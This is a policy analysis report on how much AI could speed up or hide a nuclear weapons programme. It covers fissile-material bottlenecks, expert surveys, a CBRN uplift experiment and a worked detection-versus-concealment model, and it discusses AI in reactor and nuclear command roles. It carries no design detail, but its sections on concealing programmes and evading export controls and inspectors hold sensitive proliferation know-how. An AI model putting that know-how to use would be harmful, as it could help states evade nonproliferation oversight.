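# How much AI would add to a nuclear weapons programme, and the risk of AI in control of reactors and weapons

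## What a nuclear weapon requires and where AI could enter

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting atomic nuclei, and most modern designs add fusion. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, governments, AI companies and arms control specialists have asked whether general-purpose AI models could help these weapons spread or make their use more likely. They disagree about where the danger lies. Some argue that even an AI as capable as a skilled professional would add little to a weapons programme, because the main obstacle is obtaining weapons-usable material, which advice does not produce. Others argue that AI could help a state build weapons in secret by doing the work of scarce specialists and leaving less for inspectors to detect. Still others see a greater risk in giving AI a role in running reactors or nuclear forces, where the material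 and the weapons already exist.

Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said in remarks reported by Global Security Review that AI cannot "magic up" the material for a weapon. He also said there is no evidence that large language models can pass on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and can hardly write down. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. Isabelle Williams warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise while governments have only a limited grasp of the risks.

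Stewart's and Williams's positions are compatible, since a technology that is useless for making a bomb might still be dangerous in a warning system. Stewart's position conflicts with Allison and Herzog's, but seeing where requires knowing what a weapons programme consists of.

### The stages of a programme

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), an expert study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divides a nuclear weapons programme into five stages. Research and development covers the science and the trial processes. Acquisition means obtaining source materials, equipment and buildings, often despite export controls. Production scales up the trial processes to make enough material and components. Weaponisation turns the material into a working weapon through design, fabrication, assembly and testing. Delivery supplies the missile, aircraft or other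 means of getting the weapon to its target. A state has to master all five stages, which require people with different skills, such as physicists, machinists and smugglers.

Design is not the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American think tank, judged that most states could design an early-generation atomic bomb, and noted that a number of American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified sources. A state with a design must still obtain the material, make the nuclear and non-nuclear parts, and establish that each part and the whole weapon are reliable.

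A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in this report means highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only a small share of the isotope that a weapon needs. The isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a slight difference in mass. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from spent fuel that is too radioactive for workers to handle directly. For either material, a state needs an industrial plant with specialised equipment and a trained workforce.

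The difficulty of obtaining the material depends a good deal on where a state begins. Enrichment also makes fuel for power stations, and a country that can enrich uranium for peaceful purposes can usually make enough for a weapon as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* defines breakout time as an estimate of how long a country that already has an enrichment plant would take to make one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium. This does not include the time needed to build the weapon. Material is most of the problem for a country with no plant, while a country with a large plant has already solved much of that problem and still faces weaponisation and the political decision to go ahead.

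Making the material is also the easiest part of a programme for others to detect. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, conspicuous facilities, while weaponisation can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections and accounting are called safeguards, and the intelligence services that help it have therefore concentrated on material, which both constrains a programme and can reveal it.

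Producing fissile material is easier to detect than weaponisation, but it can still go undetected. The safeguards system largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers in states that accept it. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) identifies clandestine stocks and clandestine production as the largest challenge for monitoring.

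The dispute depends heavily on which stage AI would help with. AI that helped only with weaponisation would speed up the work that inspectors see least, but the state would still have to get its material past them. If AI let a state make material in smaller or less conspicuous plants, inspectors would be less likely to detect the production. Allison and Herzog take this second possibility seriously, while Stewart's argument holds only if it is remote.

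### Who might want a weapon, and what kind

An established nuclear state already has its material, tested designs and missiles, so better design advice would change little. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear powers, which optimised their designs long ago. Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 on high operational alert aboard ballistic missiles. If AI makes these states more dangerous, it is more likely to do so by changing how they watch for attack and decide on a response.

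A state seeking its first nuclear weapon has most of the work ahead of it, and must either hide that work or accept the consequences of discovery. For Iran, these have included Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear facilities. The argument about AI and secret weapons programmes mainly concerns such states.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* lists two ways to obtain fissile material: production and theft. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, could not realistically build and run an enrichment plant or a reactor, so it would have to steal the material or receive it from someone who already had it. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, consider a modern nuclear weapon probably beyond such a group. They allow that a group might build a crude device with information that is already public, so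 they treat access to material as the main bottleneck.

The term "nuclear weapon" covers two different kinds of device. A state normally wants several deliverable weapons that can survive storage and flight and work when needed. A non-state group's crude device would need to work only once, without a missile or military standards of reliability. Both need fissile material and would produce a nuclear explosion.

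Two other events are often discussed alongside nuclear weapons, although neither involves a nuclear explosion. The first is the use of a radiological dispersal device, or "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, typically with ordinary explosives. It contaminates an area and spreads fear but sets off no chain reaction, and the material can come from the kinds of radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. The second is a release from a damaged nuclear plant. Lackner and Kara point to Chernobyl, where the radiation still has significant effects nearly 40 years after the 1986 accident. Sabotage could cause a release, as could a fault in the plant or a bad decision by its operators.

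Claims about AI and "nuclear risk" become hard to assess when they shift between these four. For instance, evidence that a model could help someone with a dirty bomb would not show whether AI gets anyone closer to a nuclear explosion, because a dirty bomb bypasses the obstacle Stewart's argument rests on.

### Uplift and human-level AI

Uplift is the usual term for the extra ability an actor gains from AI beyond what it could do with other available means, such as libraries, search engines, textbooks and hired experts. If a model produced a plausible outline of an early bomb, it would provide almost no uplift, even if the transcript looked alarming, because students produced similar outlines from unclassified sources decades ago.

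Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" more narrowly, for help that gives novices skills they would otherwise lack. They distinguish it from "raising the ceiling", which means improving what skilled and well-resourced actors can already do. The distinction is useful even if both are called uplift. Novices gain the most from explanation but are the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Experts need little explanation but might gain from faster simulation or from help with unsolved problems. Allison and Herzog suggest that established nuclear states might one day use AI to develop types of warhead that do not yet exist. A state seeking its first weapon falls between novice and expert, because it has competent engineers who have never built one. Bajema and Zarka think AI might have more effect there than in the established nuclear powers.

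Uplift at one stage of a weapons programme does not necessarily speed up the whole programme. In an invented example, a state needs eight years to produce its material and, in parallel, three years to prepare the rest of the weapon. An AI that cut the three years to one would save no time, because the material would still take eight years. An AI that cut the eight years to six would bring the weapon two years closer. If the same state started with a large enrichment plant and could produce the material in six months, preparing the rest of the weapon would be the slower task, and the first AI would save two years. People who disagree about how much AI would help a "weapons programme" may have different states in mind.

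Much of the dispute concerns AI more capable than any that researchers have tested on these questions. Human-level AI here means AI that matches skilled professionals at intellectual work, though not necessarily at physical work. Frontier AI, a term that recurs in the policy literature, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever their level. A state with human-level AI would have something like an unlimited staff of good engineers whom it could reach only by telephone. They could check calculations, diagnose a fault from a description, plan purchases and train recruits, but they could not supply uranium, factories or manual labour.

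Bajema and Zarka stress that limit, arguing that having a design does not give someone the ability to produce what it describes and that a simulation is not an experiment. They say the limit might loosen if AI were combined with capable robots, or if models advanced science on their own and so reduced the need for tacit knowledge. In Allison and Herzog's worst case, frontier systems may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

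Even in that worst case, design would be only part of the difficulty. A programme would also need fissile material, which is scarce partly because the plants that make it are hard to build and run. AI might help there too, because that work is largely engineering, which is intellectual as well as manual. It is unclear how much AI would shorten the work if its advice were as useful as a very good engineer's by telephone, since the people doing it must also find the equipment and avoid notice. Stewart thinks it would hardly shorten the work at all. Allison and Herzog expect AI to inform decisions throughout the production of material, and to have a greater effect when combined with new manufacturing methods that sidestep export controls.

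### Three routes to harm

AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe by advising a weapons programme, helping outsiders attack a facility, or having operational control of a reactor or weapon system. These routes involve different users and different obstacles.

The previous pages have mostly described AI giving advice to a weapons programme. Such advice is mainly useful to states, because only a state can act on advice about making material.

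The outsiders AI could help are thieves and saboteurs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI, held workshops on the subject with the Vienna Center in 2025. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the nuclear security experts at the workshops named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of material in a form and quantity potentially usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that seriously harms people and the environment. In either case, the AI would have to help defeat a facility's guards, barriers and computer security, which requires little knowledge of weapon physics.

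Operational control means a role in which an AI system's output changes what a reactor or weapon system does, either directly or through an operator who relies on it. This definition is broad. For example, if a model predicts that a pump will fail and operators shut the pump down because of that prediction, the model has a role in operational control even though it did not operate the pump directly. Williams makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments.

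The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight groups of possible uses of AI in nuclear weapons systems, as sorted by participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026: research and development, situation monitoring (which includes early warning of launches), decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management, and force direction. Force direction ranges from more resilient communications to a fully automated launch authority. The participants considered AI less risky in research and saw potentially extreme risk in using it to support decisions. Warhead research belongs with advice to a weapons programme, even when the programme is long-established and lawful. Most of the other groups can become operational control, depending on how far people act on the AI's output.

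It is uncertain how far any of this has gone, and the evidence is mixed. The United States is modernising its nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects attack and directs its nuclear forces. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. But Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Williams would reply that intelligence analysis is one way AI reaches nuclear decisions, even if nobody labels it nuclear.

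The scarcity of fissile material protects against some of these routes much more than others. It is a serious barrier to a state that has AI advice but no plant to produce the material. Outsiders bent on theft try to get around the scarcity by stealing from someone else's stock, and saboteurs do not need the material. Scarcity gives no protection against a mistaken warning in a state with missiles on alert. Model protections, the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop an AI model from giving dangerous help, are also uneven. They may hinder an outsider who uses a commercial model, but they do not hinder a government that installs AI in its own warning system, because the government is an authorised customer.

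The routes can also combine. An outsider might attack a plant by corrupting the information that operators get from an AI system the plant relies on. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 work and Lackner and Kara's 2025 work both left this case out and covered only how AI could help a human attacker.

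## The view that AI adds little because material is the obstacle

The view that AI adds little to a weapons programme rests on the scarcity of fissile material. The argument runs like this:

1. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, so a model that explains it gives little away.
2. The main thing a would-be nuclear power lacks is fissile material.
3. AI cannot produce fissile material.
4. A programme also needs tacit knowledge, classified design data and an organisation that can use both, and AI supplies little of these.
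5. AI therefore speeds up those who are already able to build a weapon and opens the way to few others.

Hardly anyone disputes that the basic science is public. Bajema and Zarka call it "rather simple" and well documented in open literature, although critical design details remain classified. AI companies accepted early on that information is only part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described information as one of several "ingredients" of successful proliferation, but noted that the model could describe common routes to a weapon, including successful past attempts.

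It is also true that AI cannot produce fissile material, but this does not show that AI would add little. A state needs engineers to produce plutonium, even though their knowledge alone cannot produce it. AI would add little only if it did little to help people produce the material, and that depends on how far it can make up for missing skill, data and organisation.

Bajema and Zarka describe tacit knowledge as including judgement built up by trial and error and the ability to improvise when something goes wrong. They grant that AI can put some expert insight into words and suggest ways to fix a fault, but deny that it can supply dexterity or intuition. They add that automation may create new tacit knowledge for a team to learn, because people must get used to the new systems. They seem right about dexterity, but it is less clear that they are right about judgement. Much of what an experienced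 engineer offers a junior colleague is a good guess about what has gone wrong, and an AI might learn to make such guesses.

Bajema and Zarka started from the premise that an AI model needs large volumes of relevant training data, which in this field are often classified or unobtainable. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable likewise saw room to automate weapons research mainly in areas where a lot of data has accumulated, such as simulations of explosions, ageing and safety. Newcomers mostly lack the data that established nuclear states have, though they could steal it. Bajema and Zarka warn that as weapons establishments digitise their design information, they expose more of it to AI-assisted hacking.

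People who can build advanced AI systems rarely work in the same teams as nuclear engineers. Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucratic inertia and differences in working culture to slow attempts to combine the two. This objection applies more strongly to a state that wants to build its own specialised model than to one whose engineers use a general model.

### What the experts expected

The fullest evidence for the view is the study by Bajema and Zarka. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US Defense Department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded it. Over a year, the project team reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, ran a survey and held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry worked through plausible near-term scenarios. The survey had about 150 rating-scale and comment questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents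 answered only the parts they knew about, and most of the core nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 answers.

Bajema and Zarka title their nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI could make parts of a programme faster or cheaper without making one possible for many new actors. Their respondents agreed most clearly about AI's use in research and development. Most thought that predictive AI, meaning models trained on specialised data to forecast or optimise, could help with simulation and other design calculations if good data were available. They expected generative AI, the kind used in chatbots, to help modestly and to be less useful for specialised or classified designs.

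At the acquisition stage, the study suggests that AI could help a state find weak points in supply chains and obtain goods covertly. In production, respondents expected 3D printing and robotics to help slightly with non-nuclear components, but doubted that they would help much with the most sensitive parts. For weaponisation, Bajema and Zarka list closer quality control and simulations that replace some physical tests. Delivery might gain from more accurate guidance and better maintenance.

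The survey answer on enrichment and reprocessing is the most relevant to this argument. Respondents thought AI could help optimise enrichment and deal with faults, though scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit the benefit. So even experts whom Bajema and Zarka cite for the importance of material thought AI could help produce it. Their published summary of the survey gives no percentages or estimate of the time saved, so "potentially helpful" could mean saving a few weeks or a few years.

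Bajema and Zarka write that states with strong technical expertise and resources stand to gain the most from AI in developing weapons of mass destruction, but they also expect AI to matter more to newcomers than to established nuclear powers. Both claims could apply to a state that has money and competent engineers but no bomb. Such a state could use AI to sort through technical data, reverse-engineer equipment, refine a design and automate repetitive manufacturing. Its engineers would also know enough to notice many of the AI's mistakes.

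The nuclear uses the study lists for non-state groups are mostly ways of finding weaknesses in security, key personnel and supply chains, and have little to do with building a device. Many of the experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. Overall, Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The respondents regarded disinformation and help with operational planning, neither of which produces fissile material, as the most immediate threats across all three kinds of weapon.

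### Why a programme might not use AI, and why a state might not want a weapon

Bajema and Zarka also question whether AI would be worth the effort for anyone seeking a weapon. Programmes solved many of the technical problems decades ago without AI, so it might add little. A specialised model requires money, computing power and skilled staff, while a public model may give plausible but false answers. Their interviewees complained that risk analysts overestimate bad actors' originality, when most prefer methods they know work.

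This is a good argument against expecting a proliferator to build an expensive AI system to invent a new kind of bomb. It is a weaker argument against expecting ordinary use of AI. An engineer who already uses a general model to check code or read a foreign manual needs no special investment to use it at work, and nobody in the programme has to decide to adopt AI. A state that sticks to a proven design can also use AI to build the weapon sooner.

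Bajema and Zarka make a broader argument about intent. They say that a threat exists only when someone has both the capability to build a weapon and the intention to build and use it, and that the two have rarely occurred together. They note that information useful for biological weapons has become more accessible over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone from interest to action. Conventional weapons are easier to get, use and control. A state's decision depends on political will, strategic calculation and tolerance of risk, all of which government policy can influence.

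This argument seems most persuasive about groups that could do their damage more easily with conventional weapons. It is less reassuring about a state whose leaders already want a nuclear weapon, because an improvement in capability would bring that state closer to having one.

Intent also depends partly on capability. Leaders who expect a programme to take fifteen years and end in air strikes may decide against it, but might decide differently if they thought it would take five years and stay hidden. Bajema and Zarka reply that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme, but that is the claim in dispute. If it is false, intent may change along with capability, and the argument from intent gives little extra reassurance.

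Bajema and Zarka use the point about intent mainly to criticise how much attention analysts give to AI and biological weapons. They think this attention may draw resources away from other dangers, including nuclear ones. Their nuclear concern is less about new proliferators than about the AI that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using for early warning and targeting. So a person can doubt that AI would add much to a bomb programme and still worry considerably about its use by states that already have bombs.

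### How far to trust the study

Bajema and Zarka collected expert opinions rather than comparing the work of engineers who had an AI model with that of engineers who had a search engine. They say they asked experts because there are few historical cases or good datasets to study, and much of the literature is speculative. That is a fair reason, but the experts' answers don't measure how much AI would help.

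Most of the respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the survey was designed to favour experts who advise or support governments. These experts may know a great deal about weapons programmes but share assumptions, and specialists used to well-funded laboratories could misjudge what a poorer state under sanctions would find useful. A typical nuclear question received 20 to 42 answers, so a few more respondents from elsewhere might have changed the results. The funding is less of a concern, because the agency that paid for the survey exists to counter such weapons and has no obvious interest in hearing that the threat is small.

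The speed of AI development is a further problem. Bajema and Zarka warn that the contrast between fast-moving AI and the slow-moving nuclear field can produce "dangerous complacency" among nuclear experts. The warning also applies to their own survey respondents, who answered before the models of 2026 were released. The study is dated September 2025, although the Vienna Center did not post it until January 2026.

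The study covers near-term developments, five to ten years ahead, and sets aside "speculative scenario building". This was sensible in a paper for officials who have to allocate limited resources, but it means the study cannot show how much a far more capable AI would add.

### Statements and evidence from 2026

The clearest recent statement of the argument from material came from the Frontier Model Forum in January 2026, though it concerns theft and sabotage more than state programmes. The Forum called the difficulty of obtaining suitable nuclear material the "principal bottleneck" for malicious actors, ahead of any lack of dangerous knowledge. It said that knowledge that is dangerous in itself is easier to identify in biology and chemistry. It therefore suggested that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear facilities might be a better use of effort than concentrating on the models.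 The Vienna Center (VCDNP) drew a similar lesson from consultations it ran with the Forum in 2025, concluding that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work of reducing the risk.

These statements are not independent of each other or of the earlier study. The VCDNP published the work of Bajema and Zarka and organised the workshops behind the Forum's paper. Bajema and Stewart both work at the James Martin Center, which helped to found the VCDNP. The Forum's members also have an interest in a conclusion that leaves much of the work to nuclear plant operators. The conclusion may still be right, and it seems plausible for thieves in particular, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four had reached it separately.

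The Frontier Model Forum also calls its findings preliminary and admits that companies can rarely see the sensitive or classified information needed for a proper assessment. Its statement about the bottleneck is therefore another expert judgement.

Not all specialists writing about the newest models are as reassured. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* after Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. They report that several leading AI companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That concern did not extend to nuclear weapons, as one would expect if material were the barrier for novices, but this might also reflect how hard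 it is for companies to test nuclear capabilities.

Stephen Herzog and colleagues, who also work at the James Martin Center, say that AI will affect nuclear and biological threats differently, and that weapons experts are needed to judge when a new capability becomes a concrete danger. Herzog also wrote, with Allison, the paper that takes AI-assisted proliferation much more seriously than Stewart does, so the centre evidently has no single position on the matter.

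*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about novices by comparing people planning attacks with and without an AI model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights assigned 135 people to the nuclear part, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. Some used a pre-release model from the start, while others had only public tools such as a search engine. A third of the participants revised their plans with the model on a second day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

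Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written with the model from scratch and for plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard, not the nuclear ones. Yet raters judged the instruction in 26 per cent of the model-assisted nuclear plans to be at expert level or better. Expert-quality guidance evidently did not make the plans much more likely to succeed.

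The experiment fits the argument from material rather well, because the nuclear task was to obtain material and smuggle it across a border, not to build a weapon. That task also limits what the result can show. Gupta and colleagues tested one model on people with little training, and nobody carried out a plan. A result below their threshold does not rule out some help from the model. The experiment also provides very little evidence about a government with a staff of engineers that intends to make its own material, the case on which Stewart and Allison disagree most sharply.

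### What human-level AI would change

Bajema and Zarka stop short of the strongest version of the view, which holds that even human-level AI would add little to a weapons programme. They say the physical world and tacit knowledge remain critical barriers until models match or exceed human knowledge in all domains. Their concession about AI that advances science on its own applies once models reach that level, and human-level AI would come close to it.

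Bajema and Zarka's other concession, about capable robots, concerns more than practical skill. In their appendix, they say that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could shorten timelines, reduce the space needed for production and help a programme avoid detection. They list lower personnel costs and the elimination of detectable waste streams among the economic forces behind the use of AI in nuclear weapons work. They do not show that any of this would work for making fissile material, and their respondents were sceptical about 3D printing for the most sensitive parts. Still, they leave open the possibility of less conspicuous production, and Stewart's argument depends on that possibility being remote.

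The strongest version of this view therefore needs an argument that does not depend on AI lacking knowledge. The best one is probably that most states are not held back by a lack of knowledge. A government determined to have a weapon can train or hire physicists. It cannot easily buy specialised equipment that other governments refuse to sell, or build a large plant without anyone noticing, and it would still face both problems even if AI gave it the equivalent of ten thousand extra engineers to consult. On this account, AI would mainly help with work that would not have delayed the programme anyway.

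The reply is that equipment and secrecy are partly problems of knowledge too. A state that cannot buy a component might learn to make it, and a state that knows its inspectors' methods might design a plant with them in mind. Training physicists takes years and hiring foreigners attracts attention, whereas an AI is available at once and is less conspicuous. Better advice could save a lot of time if a programme's engineers spend years failing to make their own equipment work, but it saves little if they spend those years waiting for equipment that nobody will sell them. The history of programmes such as Iraq's is better evidence of where programmes lose time than a survey of opinion about AI.

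## The view that AI could help a state build weapons in secret

AI could help a state hide a weapons programme as well as speed it up, if secrecy depends partly on knowledge. Allison and Herzog make the fullest case for this. Other governments can notice a programme through its specialists, foreign purchases and visible tests, and Allison and Herzog worry less about AI improving the bombs than about a government doing the same work with fewer of these.

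The argument is much stronger for a state that already has competent engineers, some industry and perhaps a lawful enrichment plant than for people who have none of these. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, published an overstated version in 2024, in a commentary claiming that AI could give weapons capabilities to people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material. Those people would also lack the facilities to produce it.

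### How AI could make a programme easier to hide

Any specialist in a secret programme might defect, talk or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the programme in a given year. The chance of exposure within a year would be about 95 per cent with 300 specialists and about 26 per cent with 30. Over five years, the chance with 30 specialists would rise to about 78 per cent, so an AI that replaced nine specialists in ten would probably delay discovery but not prevent it.

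Allison and Herzog think language models could replace some of this expertise by guiding less experienced staff through weaponisation. Nobody would have to build a model for this purpose. Companies train general-purpose models in mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those skills, which also apply to weapons work.

Replacing experts with AI would also remove clues to a secret programme. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, suggests that AI could detect such programmes from which scientists work together and which stop publishing. A state that relied on AI for part of the work could leave more of its well-known physicists at their universities, still publishing.

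AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* compares AI to having more physics PhDs, who also make weapons easier to acquire but whom nobody regulates like weapons. The comparison seems fair for skill but poor for secrecy, because PhDs have supervisors and colleagues who may notice when they leave for a government laboratory.

If a state's engineers use an American company's AI service, the company may have a record of their questions. So a careful government would prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

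Better simulation could shorten trial and error. Allison and Herzog note that engineers can increasingly use computers for calculations and design checks that once took large teams or full-scale tests, often with free or commercial software. A simulation is not an experiment, as Bajema and Zarka stress, and a state that skipped tests would have less confidence in its weapon. But even a partial reduction in visible testing would help a state hide its programme.

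AI might also help a state make parts that it would otherwise have to import. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machining to let a programme use smaller sites and get round export controls. AI would provide the know-how to run the machines and correct their faults.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives reasons to doubt that 3D printing would hide much. Printing is slow and poorly suited to large components, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave. An enrichment plant would give off as much heat with printed machines as with ordinary ones, and heat helped analysts to identify what is probably a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. Orders for the special metal powders that printers use could also become a new warning sign. Printing might therefore hide some of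 the purchases needed for a plant, but it would do little to hide the plant once it was running.

The argument that AI would help with concealment is strongest for a state that has a declared enrichment plant and so does not need to hide one. Such a state might be able to make enough material for one weapon in three months but need two years to prepare everything else. If it started both tasks together and inspectors noticed the misuse of the plant, governments would have most of two years to respond. If it secretly prepared the rest of the weapon first, they would have about three months. AI would make it less risky to do the secret work first by keeping that work small.

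Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) take a similar position in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They write that AI could eventually help technically advanced states get past the bottlenecks of weaponisation, but that the material constraints on building nuclear weapons are considerable. This is not independent support, because the research they cite for the point is Herzog's own article with Allison. Their claim is also narrower than the article's, which extends to the production of fissile material.

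Secrecy also affects whether a state tries to build a weapon at all. Allison and Herzog borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge by building up civilian technology while putting off the decision about a weapon, hide by pursuing a weapon secretly in the hope of presenting the world with a finished arsenal, or sprint by racing openly for a weapon. Allison and Herzog argue that hiding becomes more attractive as concealment improves relative to detection, and that leaders once deterred by the difficulty of the work may reconsider. If detection suddenly improved while a programme was under way, the state might give up, but it might also sprint.

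### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore how this contest might develop. Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference between two scores:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a proliferator's capacity to evade detection, D is the world's capacity to detect, and t is the number of years after 2025. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative index means detection has the advantage.

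P follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits set by physics and the supply of material. D rises in two steps, to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. Allison and Herzog chose different shapes because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

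They consider three rates of growth for P. In "Limited AI", the capability of technologies that help proliferators doubles every 36 months at first, and AI levels off at about the level of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", the doubling time is 25 months, close to the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips. In "Transformative AI", it is seven months, which matched the rate for some AI capabilities when they wrote.

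A formula then turns the index into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

If the two scores are equal, the chance of discovery is 55 per cent. It never falls below 10 per cent, because even a very well-hidden programme might be discovered by luck.

The last input is how often states try to build weapons in secret. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years, by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year. As a check, they count the secret programmes that began after 1991 and were exposed by 2024. There were two, or about 0.06 a year, but this leaves out any programme that nobody found.

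### The "Limited AI" scenario worked through

In this scenario the formula for P is 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)). Putting it together with the steps in D gives the following values:

| Year | P | D | RAI | Chance of detecting an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
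| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

P reaches D after about 6.3 years. The upgrade in year seven almost closes the gap between them, but the gap soon widens again. Allison and Herzog multiply the rate of attempts at each moment by the chance that an attempt escapes detection, and add up the results over the decade. The total is 0.17 undetected attempts, nearly all of them in the last four years. This gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one, since 1 − e^(−0.17) is about 0.16.

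They then repeat the calculation with what they call a "moonshot" in detection, where three large upgrades take D to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six. The upgrades might include better sensors and AI-assisted monitoring. P stays below D for the whole decade, and the chance of an undetected attempt falls to 0.3 per cent.

Allison and Herzog also run versions in which more states decide to try to build weapons once P is far enough ahead of D. In these versions, the rate of attempts can rise to four times its starting level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years under each set of assumptions.

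| Scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investing in detection can contain the risk if AI improves slowly or moderately. If it improves very fast, they think governments would gain more by limiting the spread of the most capable models or by giving states less reason to want nuclear weapons.

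### What the model cannot show

Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic and say they do not mean it to predict anything. Nobody measured the figures of 20 and 50, so the percentages show what follows from a set of assumptions, some of which are in dispute.

The model's most important assumption is that concealment improves as fast as computing and AI do. Its seven-month doubling time is based on AI capabilities, not on evidence that secret programmes are getting easier to hide. Ian Stewart, who thinks AI does little to overcome the shortage of material, would reject this assumption. The model can't be used as evidence against him, because it assumes that better AI means better concealment.

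The ceiling on P is nearly as important. It is 120, while D never exceeds 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so P must eventually overtake D in every scenario. Even the 0.3 per cent figure depends on ending the calculation after ten years. By Allison and Herzog's formula, P passes 82 about four months later. They tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above D's maximum. If material is as strong a barrier as Stewart believes, the ceiling should be below 50, and the risk would stay small however fast AI improved.

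The figures for Transformative AI depend heavily on the assumed rate of attempts. With 0.05 attempts a year and a 10 per cent minimum chance of detection, the highest possible result over a decade is 36 per cent, and the scenario produces 33 per cent. The scenario reaches 76 per cent only because Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise to almost four times its starting level. They say they based this increase on plausibility, not precedent.

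They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. This also looks wrong, because in their equation the change cuts the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 per cent. The error weakens their case for treating the minimum as one of the best places to invest.

The model probably overstates the danger in two other ways. It includes only one chance to detect each attempt, although a real programme would have to stay hidden for years. It also leaves out the possibility that a programme fails, so an undetected programme counts towards the risk even if it never produces a weapon.

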